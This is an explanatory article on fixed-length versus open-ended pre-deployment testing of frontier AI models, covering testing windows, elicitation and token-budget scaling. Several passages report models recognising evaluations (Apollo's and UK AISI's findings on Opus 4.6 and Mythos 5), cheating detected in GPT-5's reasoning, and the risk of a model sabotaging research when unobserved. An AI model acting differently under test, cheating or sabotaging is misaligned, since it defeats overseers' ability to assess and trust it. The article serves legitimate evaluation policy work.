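# Should AI models be tested for a fixed time or for as long as it takes before they are deployed?

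## What is tested before deployment, and what a time limit limits

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them for danger before deploying them. Testing usually starts while a model is still in training and continues for days or weeks afterwards. The results inform the decision about who may use the model and with what protections. Governments and non-profit groups now do some of this testing alongside the companies.

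People disagree about when testing should stop. In time-boxed evaluation, testing ends on a date fixed in advance, and whoever is in charge decides whether to deploy the model based on what the testers have found by then. In open-ended evaluation, testing ends when the results meet a stated condition or when the evaluators judge their work complete.

### From training to a decision

Developers save versions of a model, called checkpoints, during training. They often also keep a "helpful-only" version without the safeguards against misuse (refusal training, filters and monitoring). Testers want that version because a refusal hides whether the model could have done the task. Anthropic tested several checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview and looked at the trend across training as well as at the final version, according to the model's April 2026 system card, the report that a developer publishes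 with a model.

Most large developers keep their testing teams separate from the teams that build the model, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an industry report. External evaluators, meaning institutes, non-profits or firms that did not build the model, also test it. Two of these evaluators are government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before and after release. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) reports that developers may hand over models with the safeguards reduced or removed. CAISI's older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic continue in renegotiated form, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier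 AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

Some tests measure capabilities, such as whether the model can break into a network unaided or help a novice make a pathogen. The Frontier Model Forum's report describes both cheap and expensive ways to test for these. The cheapest is to check that the new model scores lower on standard question sets than an older model that the developer already considers safe. If it doesn't, testers can ask experts which skill would-be attackers usually lack, such as laboratory technique, and test for that skill. The most expensive method is a simulation in which novices attempt a harmless version of a long part of the real task, some with the model's help and some without, and testers compare how often each group succeeds.

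Tests of behaviour check what a model does when nobody has asked it to misbehave. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic used an automated auditor, a second model that stages awkward situations for the first. Anthropic also replayed a week of real prompts from its internal coding agents to see how the new model would have handled them. In tests of safeguards, specialists try to get past the refusals and filters, as a determined misuser would.

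Evaluators don't run every test on every model. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes testing in tiers, starting with automated tests. If the results are worrying or surprising, staff build tailored tools and attacks, and if those results also look bad, experts probe the model at length.

Then somebody has to decide. The Frontier Model Forum describes designated decision-makers, typically separate from the testers, who have the authority to say go or no-go and who formally accept the residual risk, the chance that a serious problem remains unfound. They can release the model, restrict it, fix it or hold it. Restriction takes many shapes. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic (2026) presented Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 as two configurations of a single new model, and gave the model's powerful capabilities as the reason for the split. Holding is the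 outcome that companies promise in their safety policies: METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists commitments to stop deployment, or even development, if a dangerous ability arrives before the protections against it. (METR is a non-profit that evaluates models.)

Fixing a model's problems produces a version that nobody has tested yet. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, raise this as a drawback of long evaluations. The developer keeps working on the model during the evaluation, so the version that outsiders examined may end up too different from the version that ships.

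### Staff, partners, public

"Deployment" covers at least three separate events. Internal deployment is use by the company's own staff and systems. The company may then release the model to selected partners, and after that deploy it publicly, to anyone or to any paying customer. Mythos Preview is the clearest case of a developer deciding on each of these separately.

Signs during training suggested that the model would be unusually strong, so Anthropic held it back from wide internal use for a 24-hour review of its behaviour, which the company had never done before. Staff got access on 24 February 2026. Further testing then showed that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems without human help. Anthropic therefore released it only to a small number of partners, for defensive security work.

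The answers can differ because each kind of deployment carries different dangers. The Frontier Model Forum points out that most misuse by people with few resources becomes a serious concern only when access is wide, so testing for it can wait until close to public release. Giving a small group of trusted partners access adds little of that risk, and a developer can cut them off quickly. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argues that internal use carries other risks before public release: thieves can steal a model's weights, employees can misuse it in secret, and a model with goals of its own could sabotage research from inside the company's systems. Testing for public release after months of internal use does nothing to prevent these harms in the meantime. At a minimum, METR wants developers to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use.

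Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release. If the testing window (the calendar period available for testing before a decision) closes on launch day, the model may already be writing the company's code while evaluators are still testing it.

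Each of these steps can also be divided into smaller ones. In a staged release, successively larger groups get access, with a decision before each group is added. Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* that the Trump administration wanted a staged release for OpenAI's GPT-5.6, with access approved customer by customer.

### Four forms of rule

"Test for a fixed time" can mean a minimum or a maximum, which causes much confusion. A minimum window protects testers from a rushed launch. The AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary route to compliance with the EU's AI Act, gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of adequate time for most evaluations. A maximum window protects developers from a slow review. Under the voluntary scheme in the White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and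 Security* (2026), developers can give the government access to a model for "up to 30 days" before they release it to other trusted partners. Only a maximum makes an evaluation time-boxed, because a minimum alone doesn't set a date by which testing must end.

A maximum testing time also needs a rule for what happens if testing is unfinished when it runs out. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposal under which CAISI would have to evaluate models before release, but developers could ship if it had not finished by the deadline. The institute objected that this requirement would only be as effective as CAISI's staffing and tools allowed. A model could launch on the same date whether CAISI was satisfied with it or had been too busy to finish the evaluation.

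A waiting period is a fixed time after training during which a developer may not put a model to a given use, whether or not tests are still running. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes one. A developer would file a checkpoint's hash, a short fingerprint of its exact weights, with an auditor, and could then use that checkpoint only for safety testing until X calendar days had passed. The whole wait is delay if the clock starts at the final checkpoint, but most of it can overlap with training if the clock starts at an earlier checkpoint that is similar enough to the final one. In that case, the rule's effect depends largely on how "similar enough" is defined.

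The last form, a stopping rule, is a condition stated in advance that determines when testing ends, without setting a number of days. The closest equivalent in the European code is a commitment by the companies that sign it to write down criteria for acceptable risk and base the decision to proceed on whether the model meets them. This is compatible with the code's 20 business days, because a developer can give testers that much time and still have to meet its risk criteria at the end.

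### Days, hours and computing budget

A limit on testing time looks like a limit on one thing. Evaluators in fact spend three: calendar days, expert hours and computing budget.

Ten people working for one week and one person working for ten weeks both provide fifty working days of expert time. If one round of testing takes two and a half days, because the model needs two days to work through a long task and a tester needs another half day to read the record and repair the tools, a five-day week has room for only two rounds in sequence, however many testers there are. The ten testers can run two rounds on each of ten problems. The lone tester can run twenty on a single problem, each building on the one before. Both complete twenty rounds, but the group has covered ten subjects shallowly, including biology, hacking and deception, while the lone tester knows one subject well and has not looked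 at the rest.

More computing budget can close part of that gap. With ten times as much, each of the ten testers could try ten variants of an approach at once instead of one after another. They would still have to choose the variants before seeing any results, which is a poor way to track down something unexpected. Computing budget can also be the tightest limit. If it covers only attempts with a small token budget (the amount of text a model may read and write in one attempt), extra weeks of staff time will not show what the model does in longer attempts.

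The *Code of Practice* lists time, computing budget, staffing and engineering support as separate requirements for an evaluation team. Charnock and colleagues explicitly assume constant staffing when they compare short and long evaluations, so more days mean more expert hours. That is reasonable for their purpose, but an evaluator with three models waiting to be tested may not be able to keep staffing constant. The access period also overstates working time. miclchen warns in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* that access seven days before launch does not imply seven days of evaluation. Even for UK AISI's lightest tier, quality checks and reporting can take longer than the tests.

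In Anthropic's 24-hour review, two of the three were plentiful and the third was scarce. A team from several departments ran about a dozen lines of testing in parallel and found no sign of coherent misaligned goals. The most worrying behaviours emerged later, during monitored internal use. Anthropic partly blames the time limit, which pushed testers towards the most blatant failures. It also cites an automated auditor that had difficulty simulating very long sessions, bad behaviours so rare that only a large number of transcripts would reveal them, and a test group too small to try the model in enough settings. A second day would have helped with some of these problems, but it would not have fixed the auditor's weakness.

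### What a clean result is worth

If a tester gets a model to break into a realistic test network once, the model can do it, even if later attempts fail. If the tester tries and fails, either the model lacks the ability or the tester has not yet found how to bring it out. Elicitation is the work of bringing out a model's abilities through prompts, tools, computing budget or further training. Failure to find an ability is only strong evidence that the model lacks it if the elicitation was thorough.

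A little arithmetic makes this concrete. Let *q* be the testers' probability, before they start, that the model has some dangerous ability. Let *p* be the chance that their search would reveal the ability if it is there. After a search that finds nothing, the probability that the ability is present is

$$\frac{q(1-p)}{1-qp}$$

Suppose there is a *q* = 30% chance that a model has an ability, and testers search for it and find nothing. If the search had a *p* = 90% chance of finding the ability if it was there, the probability that the model has it falls to about 4%. With a weaker search, at *p* = 30%, it falls only to about 23%. Both teams would report that they found no evidence of the ability.

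Nobody knows *p*. UK AISI says that it has "a long way to go" before it could claim to get as much out of a model as a well-motivated actor could. The Frontier Model Forum similarly warns that a negative result in its members' most realistic tests may come from the design of the experiment. Positive results can mislead too. Testers who tune their methods on the same tasks they later score will overestimate the model, and success on a test task doesn't establish that the model would cause harm in the world. Those mistakes are easier to catch, though, because other people can check the transcript.

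Supporters of a fixed time limit can also use this asymmetry. Since no amount of testing proves that a model lacks an ability, evaluators who must be sure before they stop can go on testing forever, and whoever decides when they are sure can block a release indefinitely. A deadline prevents that. It also lets developers plan launches and evaluators book scarce experts. If every model gets the same testing effort, a difference in results is evidence about the models, whereas with unequal effort it may only reflect who looked harder. Political pressure also favors a limit. WTOP's *Trump signs an executive order to vet top AI models* (2026) suggested that a longer review than the White House chose might have seemed too burdensome for a fast-moving, competitive industry.

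The argument against a fixed deadline is that whoever sets it must do so before anyone knows what there is to find or how much testing the model needs. UK AISI's tiered testing works because a surprising result in an early test leads to weeks of further work. Under a hard deadline, testers who find something surprising on the second-last day have time only to describe it briefly in the system card. People who may later misuse the model have no such deadline and can keep trying new prompts and tools for as long as they have access to it.

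## How long testing windows have been

Since autumn 2024, outside evaluators have typically had between a few days and three weeks with a new model before its release. OpenAI brought in outsiders months before releasing the older GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Most of these figures come from miclchen, who used Claude Opus 4.6 to find stated durations in system cards and evaluators' reports, then spot-checked and corrected the results.

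The table below adds newer models and separates access time from working time. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 supports the UK AISI and Apollo entries for that model. The June 2026 row draws on Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the September row draws on Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for their successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. The new evaluators are Apollo Research, which tests models for signs of misaligned goals, and SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks. A dash means the source gives no figure.

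| Model | Release | Evaluator | Access | Time spent testing | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Outside experts | Recruitment began about 7 months before release | – | miclchen |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | February 2024 | Outside groups | "A number of weeks" | – | miclchen |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | Outside testers | About 2.5 months before release | – | miclchen |
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | METR | 6 days | – | miclchen |
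| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | – | About 1 week | miclchen |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days | – | miclchen |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | – | 15 days (OpenAI) or 3 weeks (METR) | miclchen |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | METR | Up to 4 weeks | 3 weeks | miclchen |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | UK AISI | From 7 days before release | Under a week | miclchen, Charnock and colleagues |
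| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | – | 2 weeks | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | UK AISI | – | 8 days | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | CAISI | 1 week | At least 2–3 days of attacks on the model | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | UK AISI | – | 3 working days | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | CAISI | 1 week | – | miclchen |
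| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | Apollo Research | Under 12 days | Preliminary tests only | Anthropic, miclchen |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026, partners only | Anthropic, before wide internal use | – | 24 hours | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | – | 8 days | miclchen |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | UK AISI, on safeguards | – | A few hours plus about 2 days, continuing at release | Anthropic |
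| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | METR | 10 business days | – | Anthropic |

Testing windows shortened most between GPT-4o in May 2024 and o1-preview that September, and have shown no clear trend since. METR's time with OpenAI's models rose from six days for o1-preview to three weeks for GPT-5. Six months later UK AISI spent three working days on Opus 4.6, and in 2026 METR had two weeks with Mythos 5.1. GPT-5's window is the longest stated since o1-preview, and the only one that may have reached the European code's 20 business days. METR received its first GPT-5 checkpoint on 10 July 2025, four weeks before launch, but miclchen could not establish whether METR kept access until release day.

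Part of the drop may come from differences in what was measured. The GPT-4 figure starts from the month when OpenAI began recruiting experts, and the system card doesn't state how long any of them had the model. The GPT-4o figure is the period over which a group of testers had access to various snapshots, so someone who joined late may have had a couple of weeks. From o1-preview onwards, most rows describe a single organisation's evaluation. A like-for-like comparison would probably still show a drop, but a smaller one than from seven months to six days.

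Some sources also count calendar days, while others count business days. SecureBio's eight days with GPT-5.5 ran from a Thursday to the following Thursday and included six weekdays, whereas METR's ten business days with Mythos 5.1 were two full working weeks. This difference may explain why OpenAI reported 15 days for o3 and METR reported three weeks, since the figures match if OpenAI was counting working days. UK AISI got Sonnet 4.5 exactly seven days before launch but had to report before launch day, which is consistent with the "less than a week" that Charnock and colleagues give for both UK AISI and Apollo. Anthropic described that arrangement as "fairly short notice".

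### From months to days at OpenAI

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety testing from months to days (Semafor, *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*, 2025). The newspaper had spoken to eight people familiar with the matter (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). One current tester called the change "reckless" and thought this was the time for more caution (City AM, *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*).

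TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025) reports that testers had six months with GPT-4 and found some of its concerning capabilities only after two months. Sources put the time for o3 at under a week and complained that OpenAI sometimes had them test a less advanced version than the one it released. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, replied that the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are".

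The record supports the newspaper's account up to early 2025. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts for GPT-4 about seven months before launch, close to the six months that the newspaper's sources remembered. METR had GPT-4.5 for seven days and tested an earlier checkpoint, as the testers complained. The account fits o3 less well, because METR worked on that model for two or three weeks, but both accounts can be true if OpenAI gave some testers more time than others. After the newspaper's report, METR's windows got longer for GPT-5 and then somewhat shorter for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, so "months to days" describes what followed poorly.

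OpenAI was not the only developer whose models were tested quickly. METR did most of its work on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a single week, two months before the Financial Times story appeared. Competition between developers is a more likely explanation for these short testing periods than one company's carelessness, though the dates alone are not enough to prove it.

It is harder to judge whether OpenAI had found "a good balance", because that depends on what longer testing would have revealed. The two-month delay with GPT-4 is evidence against a very short window. But testers in 2022 had a new kind of system and fewer ready-made tests, so testers might make the same discoveries faster now.

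Automation is the best reason to expect that short testing windows can be enough. A computer can run thousands of test conversations overnight and have another model read them. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how METR used AI to review GPT-5's reasoning and detected many cases of cheating. UK AISI needed only three working days to compare Opus 4.6 with two earlier models on a suite of tasks. If evaluators already have the tests they need, a few days can be enough to run them. Automation helps much less if the model makes those tests uninformative, as happened to Apollo Research with Opus 4.6.

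### Apollo Research and Claude Opus 4.6

Apollo received an early checkpoint of Opus 4.6 on Saturday 24 January 2026 and another on Monday 26 January. Anthropic released the model on Thursday 5 February. That left at most eight working days between the second checkpoint and the launch, and Apollo has indicated that its testing window was shorter, according to miclchen.

Apollo's preliminary tests found no egregious misalignment, but the model often remarked that it might be in a test (high "verbalised evaluation awareness"). Good behaviour from a model that believes it is being tested is weak evidence about how it behaves elsewhere. Apollo concluded that it could not learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. It expected these to take a significant amount of time, so it gave no formal assessment. In a summary co-written with Anthropic, Apollo asked that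 nobody treat its testing as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

Anthropic published that summary and released the model. The process did not require Apollo to reach a verdict first. Anthropic had its own alignment assessment and one from UK AISI, but it lost an independent check on the question Apollo specialises in.

UK AISI had tested more narrowly whether Opus 4.6 would sabotage AI safety research if Anthropic used it as a research assistant. It found no sabotage in its tasks. The model said it might be in a test in only 2.3% of interactions, compared with about 11% for each of its two predecessors. The two groups used different scenarios, and a model may comment on being tested far more in one kind than another, which could explain why this result looks like the opposite of Apollo's.

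UK AISI then asked the models directly which of two conversations came from a test and which came from real use. Opus 4.6 picked out the test 80% of the time, compared with 72% for Opus 4.5 and 62% for Sonnet 4.5. Opus 4.6 was therefore better at recognising tests, although it mentioned them less in UK AISI's scenarios. UK AISI warned that this complicated its results. It added that it had tried only a limited number of scenarios, and that a model might sabotage research extremely rarely or wait until it was confident that nobody would catch it.

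UK AISI and Apollo therefore had the same doubt. UK AISI reported a narrow result and stated the doubt, while Apollo judged its results too weak to report as an assessment. Both choices seem defensible. UK AISI later confirmed that its conclusions also appeared to hold for the final model, which makes its three days of testing more useful than they would seem from their length alone.

An extra week in January, before the February launch, would probably not have fixed the problem with Apollo's evaluation, because even a research project left part of that problem unsolved. By June, UK AISI was making test environments more realistic with new methods drawn from joint research with Anthropic and others. The methods relied on access to the probabilities that the model assigns to its next pieces of text, which Anthropic does not offer to the public. In UK AISI's main tests with these methods, Mythos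 5 never mentioned that it might be in a test. But when UK AISI asked it to pick the test out of a pair of conversations, it was right 84% of the time.

### Other evaluators who wanted more time

METR ran into a similar limit when it tested the capabilities of Mythos 5 in June 2026. To find out whether the model could automate AI research and development, METR chose a minimal set of tasks meant to give a quick upper bound on the model's abilities, including 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, so the tasks could not provide an upper bound, and METR would have had to develop harder ones.

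METR still concluded that Mythos 5 was likely unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects spanning several weeks. It based this partly on general trends and extra information from Anthropic. It wrote that a more confident assessment would need more time, more evaluations and more information from the developer.

Three months later METR had ten business days with Mythos 5.1 and relied even more on information from Anthropic, which supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee who works on AI research and development. METR supplemented this with its own tests on three tasks or datasets. It came to nearly the same conclusion as in June and again called its assessment preliminary.

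In the June card, UK AISI described its findings on Fable 5's safeguards as "interim results from a compressed testing window." It was still testing when Anthropic released the model. Adapting its methods to long tasks in which the model acts by itself took some of the available time, so UK AISI warned readers not to treat its hours of testing as a measure of how strong the safeguards were.

In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, some testers said they now get days with a model where they used to get weeks. New tests have also become expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, said that to responsibly build a harder version of a cybersecurity benchmark, as it had been asked to do, the company would have to buy unpublished software vulnerabilities at $50,000 to $100,000 each. A count of days with the model leaves out both this cost and the months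 of preparation.

These complaints come from people with an interest in longer access, which is a reason for some caution. But Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that evaluators have to stay on good terms with the companies because the companies grant access voluntarily. If he is right, evaluators may worry that complaining loudly will jeopardize future access, and their public statements may understate how often time ran short.

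### Checkpoints, quotas and missing figures

Testing an early checkpoint is less informative than testing the final model if later training changes the behaviour being tested. OpenAI gave SecureBio two pre-release checkpoints of GPT-5.5 within eight days, and Apollo received its second checkpoint of Opus 4.6 two days after the first. A new checkpoint is closer to the model the public will get, but testers may have to repeat earlier work on it, and a short window leaves little time for that.

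Safeguards can change even later than the model. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), UK AISI could not verify the final configuration of GPT-5.5's safeguards. OpenAI says its own external testing campaigns confirmed that this configuration blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks. UK AISI could not establish that independently from its time with earlier versions.

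Usage quotas further limit how much testing fits in a window. Researchers often share a single access point with other testers and hit its usage cap, according to Axios. If four groups share an access point that runs at its cap for eight days, each group gets, on average, as much testing as it could have done alone in two days. System cards would be easier to compare if they gave the number of attempts alongside the testing dates.

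More information can partly make up for a shorter testing window. For GPT-5, OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist" from METR, a set of questions about whether METR's measurements might be misleading. The answers increased METR's confidence in its results. But GPT-5 also had the longest recent testing window, so the effect of the answers can't be separated from the effect of the extra days.

Different evaluators can have very different windows for the same model. METR had two weeks with Mythos 5.1, while UK AISI had none. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic declined to let the institute test the model before release. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says this was the first time UK AISI had been left out of pre-release testing of an Anthropic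 model. A British government spokesperson told ITPro that the institute had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release.

The compilation by miclchen omits every model without a published testing duration and includes a warning that the rest may not be representative. Google DeepMind's only entry, from 2024, gives no number. Anthropic's summary of external testing for Mythos Preview lists the risks that government bodies and other groups examined, but not how long each group had. The missing windows could be longer or shorter than the published ones, since a developer has little reason to publicize a two-day window but may also leave out a two-month one because it didn't think the number was important.

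### Testing before outsiders arrive

A developer may test a model for much longer than the short window it gives outside evaluators. Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview for six weeks when the company published the model's system card on 7 April 2026. In that time the company could watch the model do real work, which outside evaluators mostly have to simulate. Even so, Anthropic found oversights late in its evaluation process that had put it at risk of underestimating what the model could do.

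The table lists only one review period before internal deployment, Anthropic's 24 hours for Mythos Preview. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced a "blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use". "Blocking" means that staff cannot use the model until the evaluation is finished, so their wait depends on how long the evaluation takes.

Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, wants outside testing to start earlier too. Axios quotes him as saying that public release is no longer the important barrier, because a capable misaligned model could already do harm during training or internal tests. Outside testing during training would also give evaluators more time to build new experiments before a launch, although the model would still be changing while they tested it.

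Periods of internal use can be short. In September 2026, Anthropic wrote that its alignment assessment of Mythos 5.1 provided somewhat weaker evidence than the Mythos 5 assessment in its August risk report, because staff had used the newer model less. The company did not think this significantly changed its overall confidence, since other evidence supported the same conclusions.

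## How measured capability rises with testing effort

Whether eight days with a model is long enough depends on what a ninth day would add. Evaluators can partly measure this by giving the model more and more of one kind of effort, usually computing, and checking whether its scores keep rising. On cybersecurity tasks, the scores of most recent models were still rising at the largest budgets UK AISI tried in 2026. On a set of difficult medical questions, scores stopped rising almost immediately.

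### From a bare prompt to a tuned agent

Elicitation usually begins with the prompt. Testers describe the task, perhaps show the model a few solved examples, and ask it to reason step by step. They then add tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and agent software, often called a scaffold. This is an ordinary program that runs in a loop. The model proposes an action, the program carries it out and returns the result, and the cycle repeats. A budget of tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write, limits how long this can go on. Testers can also let the model attempt a task several times, either from scratch or by revising an earlier answer. Fine-tuning goes furthest because it changes the model itself. Testers train it a little more so that it follows instructions, uses the tools properly or stops refusing.

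Most of the skilled work is finding out why attempts fail. Under METR's (2024) guidelines, testers practise on one set of tasks and keep a second set for the final score. They read the failed practice attempts and sort the failures. They fix all "spurious" failures, such as when the agent software cut off the instructions, the model refused on ethical grounds, or the model handed in an unchecked answer with most of its budget unused. They make an honest attempt to fix "real" failures, such as bad reasoning about a tricky technical concept, but leave whatever remains. Some fixes help on one task but hurt on another. For example, an agent that checks every step makes fewer mistakes but may run out of tokens before it finishes.

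After each round of repairs, the testers run the tasks again and read the new failures. METR's procedure sets conditions for stopping but no number of days. Testers can stop once they have dealt with all the spurious failures and every major type of other failure, or once they have fixed the five most important causes if new kinds of failure keep appearing. They then run the second set of tasks and declare that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically.

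METR had not yet run a full evaluation this way and called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses". The final declaration also depends on what the testers know. METR suggested checking it afterwards by asking another team to beat the score, which would give some evidence of how good the original search was.

How much elicitation is enough depends on which attackers the testers want to imitate. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's policy of extrapolating its elicitation effort to the resources of the attackers it worries about. The review gave that policy 75% on this point and asked the developer to be more specific about the resources it assumes attackers have. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, makes the general point that a claim about a model's abilities that leaves out the elicitation is a claim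 about a testing configuration.

### Drawing the curve

An elicitation curve plots performance against effort. When effort is measured in tokens, testers can run each attempt once with a large budget and record how many tokens the model had used when it first solved the task, so they don't need a separate run for each budget.

This is how McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, drew theirs. For attempt *i*, let *s* be 1 if the model ever solves the task and 0 if it doesn't, and let *κ* be the number of tokens it had used when it first succeeded. Over *N* attempts, the share solved within *t* tokens is

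$$S(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i\,\mathbf{1}(\kappa_i \le t)$$

where the last factor is 1 if success came within *t* tokens and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model makes five attempts with 50 million tokens each. It succeeds after 400,000 tokens in one, after 3 million in another and after 20 million in a third, and it fails in the other two. Its score is 20% at a budget of 1 million, 40% at 10 million and 60% at 50 million. An evaluator who had stopped every attempt at 1 million would have reported 20%.

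The method assumes that the model would have worked the same way under a smaller budget. METR (2024) could draw its curves this way because it hadn't told its agents their budgets. An agent told that its budget is small might plan differently and do better on small budgets than the curve suggests.

McFadyen and colleagues also needed a definition of "flat". They measured growth over the last doubling of the budget and converted it to a rate per tenfold increase:

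$$g = \frac{S(\text{cap}) - S(\text{cap}/2)}{\log_{10} 2}$$

They counted growth of less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens as weak. By that standard, a curve is flat if the final doubling adds less than about 0.3 points, because the base-10 logarithm of 2 is about 0.3. If the curve is still rising at the cap, the score is only a lower bound on what the model can do. If it is flat, more tokens won't help much with that agent software and those rules, but a better tool might still raise the whole curve.

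Capability is harder to plot against expert effort, because a tester who has spent a week learning how a model behaves can't repeat the first day without that knowledge.

### UK AISI's token-budget studies

In March 2026 UK AISI and Irregular, a security company, published tests in which each gave AI agents unusually large budgets to attempt its own private hacking tasks. UK AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns (UK AISI, *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*). Both used software that condensed the earlier parts of an attempt, so the agent could keep working after the full history became too long for the model to hold at once.

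Models solved about 8% of UK AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Recent models benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers usually allow, and older models gained less. The institute warned that its samples were big enough to show the effect but too small to estimate exact success rates.

The success rate rose by roughly the same amount each time the token budget doubled. In UK AISI's illustration, a model that scores 5% with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. That is a little over four and a half doublings, so each doubling adds between five and six points. If the pattern continued, the next five points or so would require 100 million tokens per attempt, and the five after that 200 million. Each extra point takes more tokens than the last, but there is no obvious point on the curve at which to stop testing.

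Measured capability also rises with testing effort in longer attacks on simulated networks. UK AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on a 32-step attack against a corporate network and a 7-step attack against an industrial control system. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no plateau, and required no particular skill from the person running the model.

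Newer models also did better with the same budget. At 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps of the corporate attack and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8. A 59% improvement on 9.8 steps would add almost six more. The best single run reached step 22. On the industrial network, the most recent models averaged fewer than two of the seven steps.

Within months, a newer checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview completed the corporate attack in six of ten attempts and the industrial one in three of ten, according to UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* An earlier checkpoint, whose results the institute had already published, did worse. Scores can rise during a long evaluation because the developer has improved the model, not only because the testers have worked harder. Both networks were small and undefended, and the model started with some access already,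 so these results don't show that it could break into a well-defended company.

### Outside hacking, the gains vary

McFadyen and colleagues, most of them at UK AISI, then tried large budgets on other subjects. They tested six models, three successive releases each from Anthropic and OpenAI, on five public benchmarks. Each model made ten attempts at every task and could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. In half of the attempts, the model received feedback on whether each answer was right. In the other half, it received only confirmation that the answer had been saved.

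The table shows the average gain when the budget increases from what published evaluations typically use to the largest in the study. Where typical budgets vary, the starting point is the top of their range.

| Benchmark | Subject | Typical budget, tokens | Largest budget, tokens | Average gain, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
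| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench (Hard) | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains varied widely from model to model, and the FrontierMath result rests on only twelve tasks.

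UK AISI's overview, *More compute, more capability*, reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. This can be consistent with the small software gains in the table. The more generous published evaluations already allow 7 million or 16 million tokens, so most of the improvement comes before the table's starting point. The 25% gain is a good argument against testing software skills with only 1 million tokens, but a much weaker argument for allowing 30 million.

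Older models tended to stop improving at smaller testing budgets, most clearly in mathematics. On FrontierMath, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, the two oldest models compared, plateaued sooner, while later models generally kept improving at larger budgets. But on UK AISI's short hacking tasks, all ten models, including o3 from April 2025, were still improving at 50 million tokens. On the simulated corporate network, both the oldest and newest models levelled off, the oldest because it was stuck and the newest because it had already completed most of the steps.

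McFadyen and colleagues attributed the progress between generations mainly to newer models solving harder tasks and solving them more consistently. Reductions in tokens per solved task were less uniform. An evaluator who keeps last year's testing budget may therefore underestimate this year's model by more than they underestimated last year's.

Time horizons make the size of this error easier to see. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that researchers calculate them by recording how long each task takes skilled people and fitting a curve for how the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is the task length at which that chance falls to a chosen level, such as 50%. UK AISI uses 80% for its hacking tasks. Its estimate for the current frontier rises from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task to 14 hours with 50 million.

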